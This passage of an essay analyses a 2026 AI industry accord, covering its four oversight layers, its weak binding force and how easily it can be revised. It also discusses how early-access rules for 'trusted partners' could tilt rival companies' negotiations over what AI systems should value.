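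These procedures check AI systems but leave open what the systems should value. The accord mentions alignment, but each company can still choose what it aligns its models with. No signatory had to consider whether its own values would lose, so the accord is weak evidence that rivals would sign a procedure for deciding what AI systems should value. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures.

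The companies can revise these arrangements as they learn more. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models become more capable, and acknowledged that turning the four layers into law might make sense. The signatories seem to expect different things from revision. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished.

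The accord is easy to revise partly because it binds nobody tightly. Trump called it morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it created no new regulatory requirements. If a company learned that its next model would put it far ahead, the accord alone would give it no legal reason to keep complying. The auditor also has less power than a Last Judge. None of the four layers, as Mascellino and webindia123 describe them, allows an outsider to stop a model, and the board committee responsible for getting problems fixed is part of the company.

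Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (August 2026) reported on an unpublished White House framework that would give unnamed "trusted partners" early access to the most powerful models. Smaller developers worried that such rules could entrench the dominant companies. Early access could also matter if rivals chose one of these models to settle a dispute about values. A trusted partner could try out the question before the others, who would then be in the position of the group that did not look, with an expected value of 0.15 instead of 0.45. The others could protect themselves by refusing to sign until everyone had the same access.
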